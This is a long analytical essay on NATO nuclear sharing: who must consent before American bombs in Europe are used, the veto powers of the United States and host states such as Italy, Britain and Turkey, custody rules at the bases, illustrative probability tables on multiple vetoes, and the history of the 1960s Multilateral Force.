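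NATO's wartime exercises only weakly tested the allies' say in nuclear use. In a 1975 exercise, the Defence Planning Committee discussed mock requests and sent its views to the nuclear powers through the secretary general, while a mock British cabinet instructed its ambassador. The West German ambassador complained that other countries had not taken part at a high level. According to an American assessment after a similar exercise in 1977, players tended to skip the complicated process of getting 15 nations to go to war together. Michaels concludes that NATO kept its procedure vague to protect its unity in peacetime, even though this risked chaos in a war.

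### Explicit approval

NATO described a much stricter arrangement in its February 2022 factsheet. A nuclear mission can go ahead only after "explicit political approval" by the NPG and authorization from the US president and the British prime minister. There is no exception for lack of time. The NPG works by consensus, so any member could apparently stop a mission by refusing to agree.

Only four years earlier, Simon Lunn had described something closer to the Cold War practice in his chapters on consultation and procedure in *Building a Safe, Secure, and Credible NATO Nuclear Posture* (Andreasen, Williams and colleagues, 2018), a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. He wrote that consultation was widely expected but not required. He thought the Council would play the central role and France would probably join in. The NPG was poorly prepared to run a war. Its staff group met weekly,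 but NATO's ambassadors had apparently not met formally as the NPG for 15 years. Much of the serious discussion had moved to the High Level Group, a US-chaired body of senior officials from national capitals. One official told Lunn that the 1969 procedures had been "largely forgotten" since the Cold War.

It is unclear whether NATO changed the rule between 2018 and 2022 or only how it described it. British ministers have since treated the NPG's authorization as a real condition. NATO's policy statement of May 2026 also gives the group a role in crisis and conflict, which it did not have in the Cold War. But the statement describes the group as a forum for consultation and decision-making and does not repeat that a mission can proceed only with its approval. NATO updated its nuclear policy in 2024 without publishing the procedures. A policy brief by the German Council on Foreign Relations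 (DGAP) still treats it as an open question which of the old rules a future strategy should include.

Exercises have done little to prepare the allies to authorize a nuclear mission. NATO's Steadfast Noon exercise trains crews to carry out a mission, which is a different skill from getting some thirty governments to agree to one. According to Lunn, NATO's Council-level crisis exercises after the Cold War had never gone as far as a nuclear release, and officials told him that rehearsing one would scare the public. In 2023 the allies promised more exercises with a nuclear dimension.

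The factsheet is good evidence of what the allies have agreed to call a NATO nuclear mission. It is weaker evidence of what a US president would do if asked to authorize one while an ally's representative was still waiting for instructions from their government. Whether an ally's refusal would bind the United States is a separate question.

### The president and the prime minister

No one disputes the president's part, but the prime minister's is much less clear. Read literally, the 2022 factsheet would prevent a Belgian pilot from dropping an American bomb without permission from London. The other evidence better fits a narrower reading, in which each leader decides on the use of their own country's forces. A report published by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, records that Britain has assigned its own nuclear weapons to NATO since 1962. Only the prime minister can authorize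 their use, even in a NATO response, according to a government answer in Streetguide's *Parliamentary Written Question* (2024). Lunn likewise writes that either the president or the prime minister, not both, decides whether to use a weapon made available to NATO.

From the 1950s, the American president and the British prime minister had an understanding that they would jointly decide whether forces based in Britain could use American nuclear weapons. This covered even Dutch maritime aircraft that would have flown from Britain with American anti-submarine weapons. But American officials specifically noted that it did not extend to American NATO forces elsewhere. The prime minister's say was tied to British territory and British forces, and nothing in these agreements suggests a say over every NATO mission.

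British pilots would carry American bombs on Britain's planned F-35As. According to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 1st July 2025* (2025), a minister told the House of Lords that the weapons would remain under American control, that the NPG would have to agree, and that the prime minister would have to authorize the use of the aircraft. The Associated Press report carried in Fortune's *The UK is buying F-35 fighter jets capable of carrying nuclear weapons* (2025) lists the same three authorizations. In September the defence minister Luke Pollard added that the mission would operate under the supreme commander's orders, and that the prime minister could always decide that Britain would not take part (Parallel Parliament, *F-35 Aircraft*, 2025).

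A member of parliament then asked whether the prime minister would have to authorize the launch of an American weapon from a British aircraft, or only participation in the mission. Parallel Parliament's *F-35 Aircraft* (2026) records that Pollard referred him to the earlier answers. The difference matters because a government that consents only once, at the start of a campaign, may have no say over targets chosen later.

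### Handover at the base

The best public evidence for the handover is the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for U.S./NATO Dual Capable Aircraft* (2022, amended December 2024). American personnel must keep custody of a bomb until an authenticated execution message transfers custody to the allied force. The rules apply in wartime too, and although commanders may depart from many of them in an emergency, they may not depart from this one.

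Loading can come before that message. A bomb may therefore hang on an allied aircraft while still in American custody, which is what alarmed the congressional inspectors in 1960. The safeguards are now much more elaborate. Every two-person team working with the weapon must include at least one member of the American forces. On an F-35A, the switch the pilot uses to consent to nuclear release is off, under a sealed guard. The ally applies the seals and keeps the tools that mark them, and an American checks the seals before loading. If the crew runs up the engines, a physical barrier must block an unauthorized take-off. The aircraft may not move under its own power without an authenticated message, unless it must move to keep the weapon safe.

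Some of these precautions require approval from both countries. For instance, when a vault containing bombs is open, personnel may move an aircraft in or out of the shelter only with its engines off and with the approval of the American and host commanders. This is real joint consent, though it covers safety in the shelter rather than a nuclear strike.

Once the execution message arrives, American personnel unlock the bomb and the allied crew takes custody of it. The public rules allow work on the coded lock while the bomb is on the aircraft, but they do not specify whether unlocking comes just before or just after the formal transfer. The codes and the wording of the messages are classified.

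Up to this point the United States can stop the mission by doing nothing, but afterwards it depends on the crew. If commanders call off the strike, the rules require relocking the bomb as soon as practical, and only the crew could do that in the air. If the crew expects to lose the aircraft, it should make the bomb safe and, where the equipment allows, disable it. American custodians take the weapon back if it returns unused. The present rules openly provide for the kind of transfer that officials denied in 1960 when they defended the Genie plan.

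### The host's order and the flight

The host government decides whether its aircraft and people can be used. Lunn writes that using an allied aircraft would require the host country's assent as well as the president's release of the bomb. Assent is needed because the crew would otherwise be acting on an international commander's orders. European officials had worried since the late 1950s that their units might use nuclear weapons on the supreme commander's word alone. In 1967 West Germany proposed that its government should have to confirm any selective nuclear strike by German forces under the supreme commander. How the Belgian or Dutch government would convey its assent today, and to whom, is not public.

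The host would probably have time to decide whether to take part. In 2018 Lunn reported that allied aircraft needed at least 30 days to become ready for a nuclear mission, partly because air forces had been using them for conventional operations. NATO now refers only to "various levels of readiness". Even if aircraft can now be ready sooner, preparing crews and loading bombs would give the host many chances to object before the final order.

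The host government's control lasts longer than Washington's. The host can keep its aircraft on the ground before the handover, refuse to let it take off afterwards, and presumably call it back in flight. The American veto ends at the base. During the flight, Washington could ask the supreme commander to order a recall, but it could no longer lock the bomb, so only the host could physically stop the mission. With the Thor missile, both governments lost their veto at launch.

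## What the host state can and cannot veto

A host government can keep its own pilots from dropping an American bomb, but it is much less clear whether it can keep Americans from dropping one stored on its soil. Several hosts obtained a written promise that Washington would seek their agreement, or at least consult them. But no host has its own lock on the bombs now in Europe, so a government that wanted to enforce the promise would have to use its control over aircraft, runways and airspace.

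### What the agreements promise

Britain has the oldest promise, an understanding reached with the United States in October 1951 that the use of American bases in Britain in an emergency would be a matter for joint decision. Macmillan told Parliament that it "depended upon no formal document", according to Hansard (1957), the official record of debates. Churchill and President Harry Truman confirmed it in a communiqué in January 1952. Asked in 1960 which non-nuclear uses of the bases needed a joint decision, Macmillan replied that the understanding was not limited to nuclear weapons (Hansard, 1960). A defence minister later quoted the communiqué in answer to a question about American conventional weapons (Hansard, 1986).

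None of this settled who would make the decision, or how they would reach it with Soviet bombers on the way. Jones's *A matter of joint decision* (2024) shows that the British government needed its own retaliation procedures and that Parliament was pressing it for a clearer agreement with the Americans. The result was the Murphy–Dean agreement, named after Robert Murphy and Sir Patrick Dean, the officials who led the talks. The US and UK governments' *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* (1958) states that the two leaders would make the joint decision themselves and "would speak personally with each other".

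The Murphy-Dean agreement covered British medium bombers carrying nuclear weapons, Britain's Thor missiles, and units of the US Strategic Air Command stationed in Britain. The US and UK governments had already agreed in February 1958 that any Thor launch would need a joint decision. Tactical bombers assigned to NATO were a harder case, because NATO's supreme commander is also an American commander. In an *Aide Memoire* of May 1958, British officials accepted that he probably had a field commander's authority to use American forces to repel an attack on them, but maintained that he would still need a joint decision to use the American tactical bombers in Britain. Murphy and Dean agreed that the basic understanding applied to those bombers' bases and left the detailed procedures for later.

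The agreement applies only in Britain, and it preserves the American right to redeploy units from British bases elsewhere. If a prime minister refused to let bombers attack from eastern England, the United States could therefore move them to another country and attack from there. American procedures also let Strategic Air Command launch its alert bombers on warning of an attack. The bombers would fly towards their targets but turn back at a set line unless they received further orders. They could thus have left Britain before the two leaders had spoken, and the joint decision would have governed only whether they went on to attack.

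Later presidents and prime ministers updated and reaffirmed the agreement, according to Jones. In 1983, when American cruise missiles were about to arrive in Britain, some politicians demanded a physical dual-key system for them. Instead, the government published a more explicit assurance that nobody would fire a nuclear weapon from British territory without the prime minister's agreement.

Italy obtained the most direct wording of any host whose text is public, but only after a long argument. In the 1950s, Italy and West Germany had accepted American weapons without asking when or how the United States might use them, according to the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I*. Italy had let the Americans keep nuclear weapons at Aviano without giving even informal approval, and had never asked how many there were. By 1961 it wanted to know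 the numbers and to have the same say over the use of bombs and other weapons that it already had over the Jupiter missiles.

The State Department resisted a bilateral understanding with Italy on the use of the weapons. In a telegram of 27 July 1961, released by the National Security Archive, it told the embassy in Rome that no other stockpile agreement contained one, and that other allies might demand the same if they heard about Italy's. It also feared that hosts might then ask for physical control procedures "to make such understandings effective", which could slow NATO's forces in an emergency. American officials evidently saw that a host would struggle to enforce a promise alone. They offered Italy a vaguer sentence about approved NATO plans and policies instead.

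Norstad, the supreme commander, thought the United States could not legitimately deny the Italian request. He preferred the word "consultation" to "agreement", the embassy reported that September in another cable from the National Security Archive, but Italy held out for "agreement". Under the notes the two sides exchanged on 13 January 1962, the decision to use the weapons "will be taken only in agreement with" both governments. The US State Department's *Transmitting Documents Constituting Military Atomic Stockpile and "Consent" Agreements* (1962) encloses the notes.

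That wording has no exception for lack of time. But under the next sentence, taken almost word for word from the Thor agreement, the two governments would decide in light of the circumstances and with regard to Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which treats an attack on one ally as an attack on all. Italy could still refuse, though the United States could argue that it should not while an ally was under attack. Either government could also ask to review the procedure if NATO adopted its own rules, so the 1962 wording may have been replaced later.

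It is also uncertain whether the promise covers Aviano. The notes refer to American weapons in Italy for possible use by NATO forces under the supreme commander, which could include American squadrons. But the Italian defence staff summary *Appunto CSMD US Nuclear Weapons Storing in Italy* (Rossi, 1965) concerns agreements on weapons assigned to Italian units in NATO. If the agreements covered only those weapons, they would exclude the bombs for American aircraft. The summary is weak evidence for this narrower reading, since the Italian staff had most reason to write about its own units, but it makes the broader reading unsafe to assume.

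Canada's agreement shows how a host state's right of consent can weaken once officials work out the procedures. In January 1963 Lester Pearson, then leader of the opposition, told Canadians that under nuclear sharing an American finger would be on the trigger and a Canadian finger "on the safety catch". He became prime minister that year and insisted on joint authorization. According to Majnemer, the Canadian military objected because the weapons were for shooting down Soviet bombers. The officers argued that a two-key system might suit offensive weapons, but air defence crews could fire only when the enemy was overhead.

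Under the 1963 agreement, the United States and Canada would consult before release "where practical", but crews would use the warheads only when both governments had authorized it. In 1965 an exchange of notes defined emergencies in which the commander of NORAD, the joint North American air defence command, could go ahead without Canadian authorization. One was a Soviet attack on North America or on another NATO ally. Such an attack was the main reason for having the weapons, so Canada had no veto in the case that mattered most. The United States withdrew the weapons in 1984.

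West Germany secured less on paper, although it hosted American weapons in the most likely theatre of war. The arrangement Johnson approved in 1968 provided for consultation, not consent, and was not part of the original stockpile agreement. In June 1989 a British MP asked the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, whether anyone could use nuclear weapons in Britain or West Germany without the consent of the government concerned. Her reply, printed in Hansard (1989), is consistent with this difference between the two countries. She mentioned joint decision only for American bases in Britain. For the allies in general she cited consultation and the "special weight" given to the countries most affected, and she declined to reveal the details.

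The other hosts' agreements are still classified. Of the five countries generally accepted as hosts today, only Italy has a public text that requires its consent, and only Germany has a known promise of consultation. Belgium, the Netherlands and Turkey may have obtained as much as Italy did, or nothing. The common claim that Belgium must agree to any use of the bombs at Kleine Brogel is therefore based only on the fact that Belgian pilots would deliver them.

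American military orders treated host agreements as binding where they existed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, from the Eisenhower years, contains instructions for using nuclear weapons in an emergency. It required the commander to comply with applicable agreements, "if any", when firing from friendly foreign territory, even after a nuclear attack on the United States. A similar passage in the Joint Chiefs' *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* refers to agreements with the government that had sovereignty over the country concerned. The surviving passages suggest that the promises were more than diplomatic courtesy, though censors have removed much of both documents.

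Some host states had no agreement requiring Washington to consult them before using nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive's *US Nuclear Weapons Posture During Cold War* (2020) describes a Kennedy administration document that records which governments Washington did have to consult. The document also covers deployments in countries whose governments Washington believed it did not need to consult at all.

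### What a host could stop in practice

If the United States wanted to use the bombs and the host state refused, the outcome would depend mainly on whose aircraft would carry them. The table shows what each government could physically do, leaving aside what it may have promised.

| Weapons | Could Washington use them alone? | Could the host use them alone? | What the host could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
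| Bombs at Ghedi, for Italian aircraft | Not with Italian aircraft; perhaps by bringing in its own or moving the bombs | No | The Italian flight, by ordering its crews to stand down |
| Bombs at Aviano, for American aircraft | Yes, unless Italy obstructed the flight | No | Nothing merely by declining to take part; it would have to obstruct American aircraft or personnel |
| Bombs at Incirlik, with no resident American aircraft | Only after flying aircraft in or taking the bombs elsewhere | No | The arrival of aircraft or removal of bombs, if it could enforce a refusal |
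| US strategic forces at home and at sea | Yes | No | Nothing |

At Ghedi, the Italian government could stop the planned mission by ordering its crews to stand down. Majnemer calls this a "practical veto" and points out how the United States might get around it. The American squadron could keep the bombs in their vaults until American aircraft collected them, or the United States could fly the bombs out of Italy.

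Moving the bombs by air or by road would involve the Italians again. The American aircraft would have to land at an Italian air base. Under the 1962 stockpile agreement, Italian forces were responsible for transporting the weapons within Italy and for their external security during transport, though the weapons stayed in American custody. The United States was responsible for moving them from the point where they left the country. An American commander who wanted to move bombs by road against Italy's wishes would have had to do so without the Italian convoy provided for in the agreement.

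Moving the bombs by air would be easier. Kristensen and colleagues reported in 2023 that Ghedi, like Volkel, was getting a parking area for C-17A transport aircraft, which would also help the United States remove its bombs if the host did not cooperate.

The Americans might not use Ghedi's bombs, because they could use their own aircraft and the larger stock at Aviano. If Rome objected, it would have to close its airspace to the aircraft or block American movements on the ground, because withholding its help would not stop them. American crews might ignore the airspace closure. Majnemer considers it unclear whether any host would be willing or able to do either. Italian forces would be obstructing the nuclear-armed aircraft of their most powerful ally, probably in the middle of a war.

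Turkey may be better placed than Italy to stop an American strike from its territory, even without a public consent agreement, because the American aircraft would have to fly in first. Turkey could refuse to let them land before anyone opened a vault. The United States might send them anyway, but landing at a Turkish base against the government's will would be much harder than taking off from Aviano, in Italy, where the aircraft are already based with the bombs.

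The absence of aircraft also limits Turkey. Chatham House noted in 2020 that any Turkish delivery would probably depend on F-16s from other bases, at Balıkesir and Akıncı, which would make a mission slower to plan and carry out. Turkey would still need the United States to release and unlock the bombs, so although it can make them difficult for Washington to use, this brings it no closer to using them itself.

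Host states have no opportunity to block the use of most of the American arsenal. Betts observes that in the 1950s allies could not have stopped Strategic Air Command or the navy's ballistic missiles from striking if the president ordered it. They still could not stop a missile launched from North Dakota or from a submarine. An ally could object if American strategic bombers needed its bases, as Britain could under the Murphy–Dean agreement, but the president could choose a bomber or missile that didn't need them.

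Allies that host no bombs have even less power over the bombs in Europe. Some of them contribute refuelling, reconnaissance and attacks on enemy air defences through the programme formerly called SNOWCAT. Washington might lose this help if it acted without the Nuclear Planning Group's approval. But it could use its own aircraft instead, and Majnemer thinks some participants might help anyway, depending on the target.

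### Why the two vetoes are unequal

Because the United States controls the bomb, it can veto the bomb's use by doing nothing. Until the Americans unlock the bomb and hand it over, no host can get around their refusal by finding another aircraft or base.

The host can veto the use of what it contributes. Belgium can withhold Belgian aircraft and crews, and Italy can withhold Italian ones. This veto also works by inaction, so it is dependable at Kleine Brogel and Ghedi. It is not dependable when the United States can replace what the host withholds. American pilots can fly American aircraft, and the president has many other nuclear weapons that could strike the same target. The host has no other supplier if Washington refuses to provide a bomb.

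A host that fears attack may still benefit from refusing. If Italy refused and the Americans moved the bombs to another country, a nuclear strike could still go ahead, but not from Ghedi, and an enemy might then spare the base. Majnemer cautions that an enemy may hold a host responsible for an attack from its soil whether or not it consented. An enemy deciding whether to destroy the bombs before they could be used would consider the host's objections only if it believed they could affect the decision to use them, so a veto that outsiders cannot verify gives the host limited protection.

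Both governments must therefore agree only when an allied crew delivers an American bomb. If an American crew delivers a bomb from the same country, the United States may legally or politically need the host's agreement, but it can physically act without it unless it needs something that only the host can provide. Launching a missile from the United States requires no host's agreement.

### Would Washington respect a refusal?

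Chatham House makes the most confident case that hosts have a real veto. It points out that they control the bases and belong to the Nuclear Planning Group, so they can object to particular scenarios while NATO is still planning. It argues that they could also prevent a decision in a crisis if they really wanted to. The planning role matters because it lets a host object before an armed aircraft reaches the runway. If the Dutch government told NATO in peacetime that its crews would never fly a certain kind of mission, planners would be foolish to count on them for it.

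The United States also needs the hosts for much more than nuclear weapons. American forces would use European ports, depots and air bases to fight a conventional war, and a president who launched a nuclear strike from a country that had refused permission might lose access to them. The American embassy in Rome made a similar argument about peacetime in 1961, warning that further resistance to Italy's requests could undermine the mutual trust on which nuclear cooperation rested. Italy might then limit the number of weapons by restricting storage space, because the draft agreement gave it a say in where they would be stored.

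A signed consent agreement makes it harder for Washington to ignore a host's refusal. Without one, Washington could say that it had listened to the host and disagreed. Italy's 1962 agreement would force it to argue that the agreement no longer applied, did not cover the weapons in question, or had to give way to an emergency. The State Department resisted the consent clause for months, which suggests that its officials did not think they could freely ignore it.

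The same history supports the sceptics. American officials accepted the consent clause for Italy, but only the Jupiter missiles had an Italian key, as Majnemer notes. For the bombs and other weapons, Italy had a written promise and had to trust Washington to keep it. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the United States insisted throughout the early Cold War disputes over consultation that no president would let others veto American use of nuclear weapons.

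The political damage from overriding a host is also least likely to deter a president in an extreme emergency. A president who believed that a nuclear strike would save an American army, or prevent a second attack on an American city, might accept a ruined relationship with Italy. Losing the bases there would hurt, but the aircraft would already have left. The 1965 exceptions for Canada show that an ally could agree in advance that its consent would not be required in such an emergency.

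This problem could arise from a plausible disagreement. Majnemer cites a study in which most German and Dutch respondents opposed using nuclear weapons even in response to a Russian nuclear strike, although support had risen since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A government could share its voters' reluctance just when Washington thought a strike was necessary. Peacetime polls are a poor guide to what a cabinet would decide under attack, but they give planners reason to take the possibility of refusal seriously. Turkey is another host that could plausibly refuse, since it has closer relations with Russia than the other hosts do and has been willing to block NATO decisions.

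Majnemer leaves open whether the hosts' powers amount to a full veto against a determined United States. "Veto" seems too strong for an American flight from Aviano. Italy could impose consequences, perhaps severe ones, if the president ignored its objection, but the president could decide to accept them. At Ghedi, by contrast, Washington could not make an Italian pilot take off by accepting worse consequences.

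A host can limit what Americans do from its territory more reliably by setting conditions before a crisis than by blocking a runway in the middle of a war. It can refuse to accept more weapons, restrict storage or, like Turkey, refuse to let American aircraft stay permanently.

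## What a second veto costs

Each government that can veto a nuclear strike makes an unwanted strike less likely, but it also makes a wanted strike less certain, because it may refuse unwisely. Majnemer calls this a trade-off between credibility and consensus. NATO's bombs deter an enemy less if every ally must agree to use them, but the allies have more reason to fear the bombs if the American president can act alone.

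### The arithmetic of consent

If n governments must all consent to a strike, and each consents independently with probability p, the probability that they all consent is pⁿ. Suppose each government consents to a justified strike with probability 0.9 and to an unjustified one with probability 0.1.

| Who must consent | Chance that a justified strike goes ahead | Chance that an unjustified strike goes ahead |
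|---|---|---|
| One government, acting alone | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Both of two | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| All of five | 0.59 | 0.00001 |
| Any two of three | 0.972 | 0.028 |
| Any one of three | 0.999 | 0.271 |

The two-of-three figures come from 3p²(1 − p) + p³, the chance that exactly two governments consent plus the chance that all three do. All these numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how well governments judge nuclear strikes.

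A second veto cuts the chance of an unjustified strike from 10% to 1%, but it also cuts the chance of a justified strike by nine percentage points. A third veto cuts the chance of a justified strike by another eight points and the chance of an unjustified one by less than one point, because so little of that risk is left. If justified and unjustified proposals are equally common, a third veto is worth having only if an unjustified strike would do at least nine times as much harm as failing to carry out a justified one. For a fourth veto, it would have to do at least 81 times as much harm. Someone who thinks a wrongful nuclear strike is worse than almost anything might still want a third or fourth veto, but each would block far more justified strikes for every unjustified one it prevented than the second veto does.

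The Nuclear Planning Group has 31 members. If each independently consented to a justified strike with probability 0.9, they would all consent about 4% of the time. Even with a probability of 0.99, at least one would refuse in more than a quarter of cases.

Real allies do not judge independently, because they share intelligence, train together and would talk throughout a crisis. If two governments always reached the same verdict, the second veto would change nothing. If the second government followed the first half the time and judged for itself otherwise, a justified strike would go ahead with probability 0.855 and an unjustified one with probability 0.055. The second veto would then block fewer justified strikes than the table suggests, but it would also give much less protection against unjustified ones. If Washington believed a false warning, Rome might well believe it too, particularly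 if the warning came from Washington.

A government may also refuse for reasons unrelated to whether the strike is justified. A host that expects retaliation against its own air base has a reason to refuse that a distant ally does not have. Under a unanimity rule, a broken communications link has the same effect as a refusal, which is why American officials in 1968 opposed a Council veto after release. An enemy can concentrate its threats on the most reluctant government, since it needs only one refusal.

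On these numbers, a two-of-three rule does better than a single decision-maker on both counts. But any member can be outvoted. The United States might see its weapons used over its objection, and an ally might become party to a nuclear war it had voted against.

### The Multilateral Force

NATO's most serious attempt to share the decision itself was the Multilateral Force, which Washington promoted in the early 1960s. Time described a planned fleet of 20 surface ships armed with Polaris missiles and manned by mixed allied crews. The members would own the weapons jointly. Betts recounts that the plan grew out of a larger idea of Eisenhower and General Norstad's, who had imagined NATO as "the fourth atomic power", and that in 1960 officials considered putting 300 Polaris missiles under the NATO Council.

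Kennedy was unenthusiastic about the proposed multilateral force. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he told a White House meeting in February 1963 that the British were not for it, the French were against it and the Italians had no deep interest in it. The Germans were reportedly interested, but he thought they might change their minds "once they realized how little they were getting for their money". The working estimate was $1.8 billion for eight submarines, or slightly more for 25 surface ships. Kennedy doubted that the force could attract anyone unless the United States gave up its veto. He saw no justification for giving it up, because that would amount to admitting that European and American interests differed.

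Livingston Merchant, the ambassador Kennedy was sending to sell the plan in Europe, suggested requiring unanimity. The committee proposed in his instructions could authorize firing only by a unanimous vote, according to CVCE, a research centre in Luxembourg that publishes documents on European history. Kennedy approved wording that made "no apologies" for this position, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*.

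When Kennedy approved those instructions, he learned that the fleet would require a change in the American law on custody. His advisers wanted the United States to control the fleet "at the summit", through its vote, as the other members did. They argued that the plan would have little political appeal if Americans alone also held the warheads at every level below that. The United States would still have had a legal veto through its vote in a committee, but it would no longer have had a guard beside the weapon.

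When Prime Minister Harold Wilson's new government discussed its own version of the force with President Johnson in December 1964, the British defence secretary, Denis Healey, asked whether a permissive action link should make the veto physical as well as legal. He also asked how the suppliers would recover their weapons if NATO collapsed. He foresaw at least three vetoes, one each for the United States and Britain as suppliers and one for the other members, who could settle among themselves how to use it. He added that, for the sake of equality, the Germans might need one of their own. The National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1964) records the exchange.

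Betts lists majority voting among the other options. The table shows how each rule would have affected West Germany, the ally the force was mainly meant to satisfy.

| Rule | If Bonn wanted to fire and Washington did not | If Washington wanted to fire and Bonn did not | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | The fleet stays silent | The fleet stays silent | Any member could paralyse the force |
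| Vetoes for the United States, Britain and the other members as a group | The fleet stays silent | Bonn must persuade the group to refuse | Bonn would rank below London |
| Majority vote with no American veto | The fleet might fire | The fleet might fire | Washington would not accept it |

A unanimity rule would have let West Germany veto launches by the fleet, but it would not have eased any German fear that the Americans would fail to act. Majority voting might have eased that fear, but it would have let other countries fire on Germany's behalf even if Germany objected. A later RAND study, quoted by Betts, observed that nobody was sure whether the Europeans wanted a finger on the trigger or on the safety catch. Betts thinks they wanted both, as the Americans did, and no rule could give every country the power both to launch and to prevent a launch.

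American officials disagreed about what the Germans wanted. Walt Rostow told Kennedy that Bonn cared little about control. He thought the Germans trusted the United States more than they trusted the British, French or Italians, and wanted "first-class citizenship" and a tie that Washington could not undo. But in March 1964 The Harvard Crimson reported that the West German defence minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, talked openly of persuading the Americans to give up any special veto once the force existed. Germany was to pay 40% of the cost. Healey told the Americans that those who insisted on basing the weapons in Europe generally hoped for an eventual end to the American veto, according to another record from the National Security Archive.

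While offering Bonn a share in control of the force, Washington had to assure Moscow that the share included no power to fire. In June 1964 the US secretary of state, Dean Rusk, asked the Dutch foreign minister to explain to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the force was not meant to give Germany control of nuclear weapons. The Wilson Center's *Meeting Minutes, Council of Ministers of the Netherlands, 'Multilateral Nuclear Force'* (1964) records the Dutch cabinet's discussion. Harold Wilson said that he had gone further on a visit to Moscow, telling the Russians that the plan would put German fingers on the safety catch.

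Many officers thought mixed crews impractical, but Germany, Greece, Turkey, Italy and Britain agreed to join a trial aboard an American destroyer, according to *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Johnson*, while Belgium declined. The dispute over control was harder to resolve. On 17 December 1964 Johnson decided that any charter must require American consent to fire. He would reconsider only if the major European nations achieved full political unity, with a central authority that could decide on nuclear use, and even then all the members would have to approve the change. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 322* (1964) also forbade American officials to press for a binding agreement. Five days later NZPA-Reuter's *N.A.T.O. May Change Nuclear Policy* reported that an early agreement on the fleet seemed to have become less of a priority. By April 1966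 Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they should concentrate on nuclear consultation instead, according to the U.S. State Department's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 345*, and NATO created the Nuclear Planning Group that December.

### Wohlstetter's objection

Even a perfect voting rule would not have solved the force's problems. Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, wrote in a 1961 article that Betts quotes that joint controls gave "no assurance that the NATO strike force will itself respond", and no assurance that the much larger American Strategic Air Command would hold back.

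If Washington and Bonn each had a veto over the fleet, the fleet would join an unjustified strike 1% of the time. The president would still order the strike with other American weapons 10% of the time, so Germany's veto would cover only missiles that the United States did not need. If Bonn instead feared that Washington would abandon it, the fleet would not help either, because Washington could block its use.

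Two British ministers made much the same point in December 1964. Healey noted that a shared force could be only a fraction of American capacity. Patrick Gordon Walker, the foreign secretary, added that putting mixed-nationality crews in charge of one wing of Minutemen, the American land-based missiles, would not bring the rest under shared control.

Joint control also would not have made the fleet any better at surviving a Soviet attack. The surface ships that gave Europeans the largest role were also the most exposed. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter's earlier essay for RAND, had warned that forces close to the enemy faced especially stringent conditions, whether one government or several controlled them.

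The objection holds only if the supplier has other weapons that can do the same job. A partner with a veto over the only such weapon could prevent its use. No European ally ever had such a veto over the United States, and the American arsenal of the 1960s was so large that no plausible shared fleet could have changed this.

### What symbolic sharing is worth

Betts argues that nuclear sharing, as NATO has practised it since the 1960s, neither lets an ally use a bomb if Washington goes back on its promise nor stops Washington from escalating against the ally's wishes. Betts therefore calls sharing a symbolic compromise between dependence on the United States and full nuclear independence.

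He grants that symbols have some value, because they can suppress or divert criticism, and that the present arrangement costs less than the alternatives. He also thinks the Multilateral Force was somewhat useful as a talking point, since debating it let diplomats appear to address the allies' dilemma without making a choice that would have exposed the plan's weakness. But he thinks the symbol can hide that dilemma only as long as confidence in the United States does not fall further.

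Michael Rühle, who spent over 30 years on NATO's international staff, gives the best statement of the other side. Writing in a personal capacity in *U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, Rühle (2026) argues that critics ask the wrong question when they ask whether a president would trade New York for London, because the answer will always be no. In his view, the United States never promised to make that trade. It promised only not to rule out a nuclear response to an attack on an ally, and that promise rests on the political, military and economic ties between the United States and its allies.

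On this view, sharing helps to maintain those ties. Allies take part to show that they will carry some of the risk and burden, and to be heard when NATO discusses nuclear policy. Rühle points to Germany, which ordered F-35s right after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 to stay in the mission. He also believes the American promise discourages allies from seeking their own weapons.

Betts and Rühle agree that the president makes the final decision, but they disagree about whether nuclear sharing can still change anyone's behaviour. Germany's purchase is good evidence that its government valued a place in the mission, but it doesn't show how much influence that place brings. There is better evidence that allies influence peacetime planning, where they helped write the 1969 guidelines, than that they influence any decision about an actual strike. Shared risk also seems to be more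 than a gesture, because a country that trains crews for the mission and lets its air base become a target accepts a burden that a country offering only a statement of support does not.

Supporters of the deployment also make a military argument. In Majnemer's summary, they see the bombs in Europe as a limited option for cases in which a strike by American strategic forces would be disproportionate. If they are right, the shared bombs are not fully replaceable, and a host's refusal matters more than Betts allows. But American aircraft can carry the same bombs, so this is a stronger argument for keeping B61s in Europe than for having allies drop them.

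### What the public would accept

For much of the time since the Cold War, NATO kept the bombs for political reasons, including cohesion and bargaining with Russia over Russia's short-range weapons. People could value the bombs for bargaining without thinking about using them. Majnemer expects voters and politicians to look harder at the rules for their use now that war with Russia seems more likely.

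*Hawks in the Making?*, a 2023 survey study by Michal Onderco, Michal Smetana and Tom Etienne, found German and Dutch majorities against nuclear use, even after a Russian nuclear strike. Majnemer thinks retaliation for such a strike is the case where all the allies would be most likely to agree. The respondents therefore rejected nuclear use where the argument for it is probably strongest.

A survey majority against use can't be converted into a value of p, because cabinets would make the decision, but it suggests that 0.9 is too high for some hosts. If the president consented to a justified strike with probability 0.9 and a reluctant host with probability 0.5, both would consent only 45% of the time. Majnemer adds that the hosts now lie well behind NATO's eastern border, so they have more reason to worry about escalation than about a sudden Russian advance. Poland and the Baltic states may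 worry more about the advance.

Governments and the public can fear different things. Betts writes that European policymakers worried about abandonment, while the public was strongly anti-nuclear and worried more about entrapment. South Korea may show the reverse. In surveys there, up to 76% of the public favoured a national nuclear arsenal, while about two-thirds of elite respondents opposed one or were unsure. Well over half of the elite respondents who opposed one preferred a sharing arrangement with "dual control" by Seoul and Washington. The least popular option was returning American weapons to South Korea under American control alone. Betts infers that these respondents mainly wanted a veto, which would not help them if the United States failed to act.

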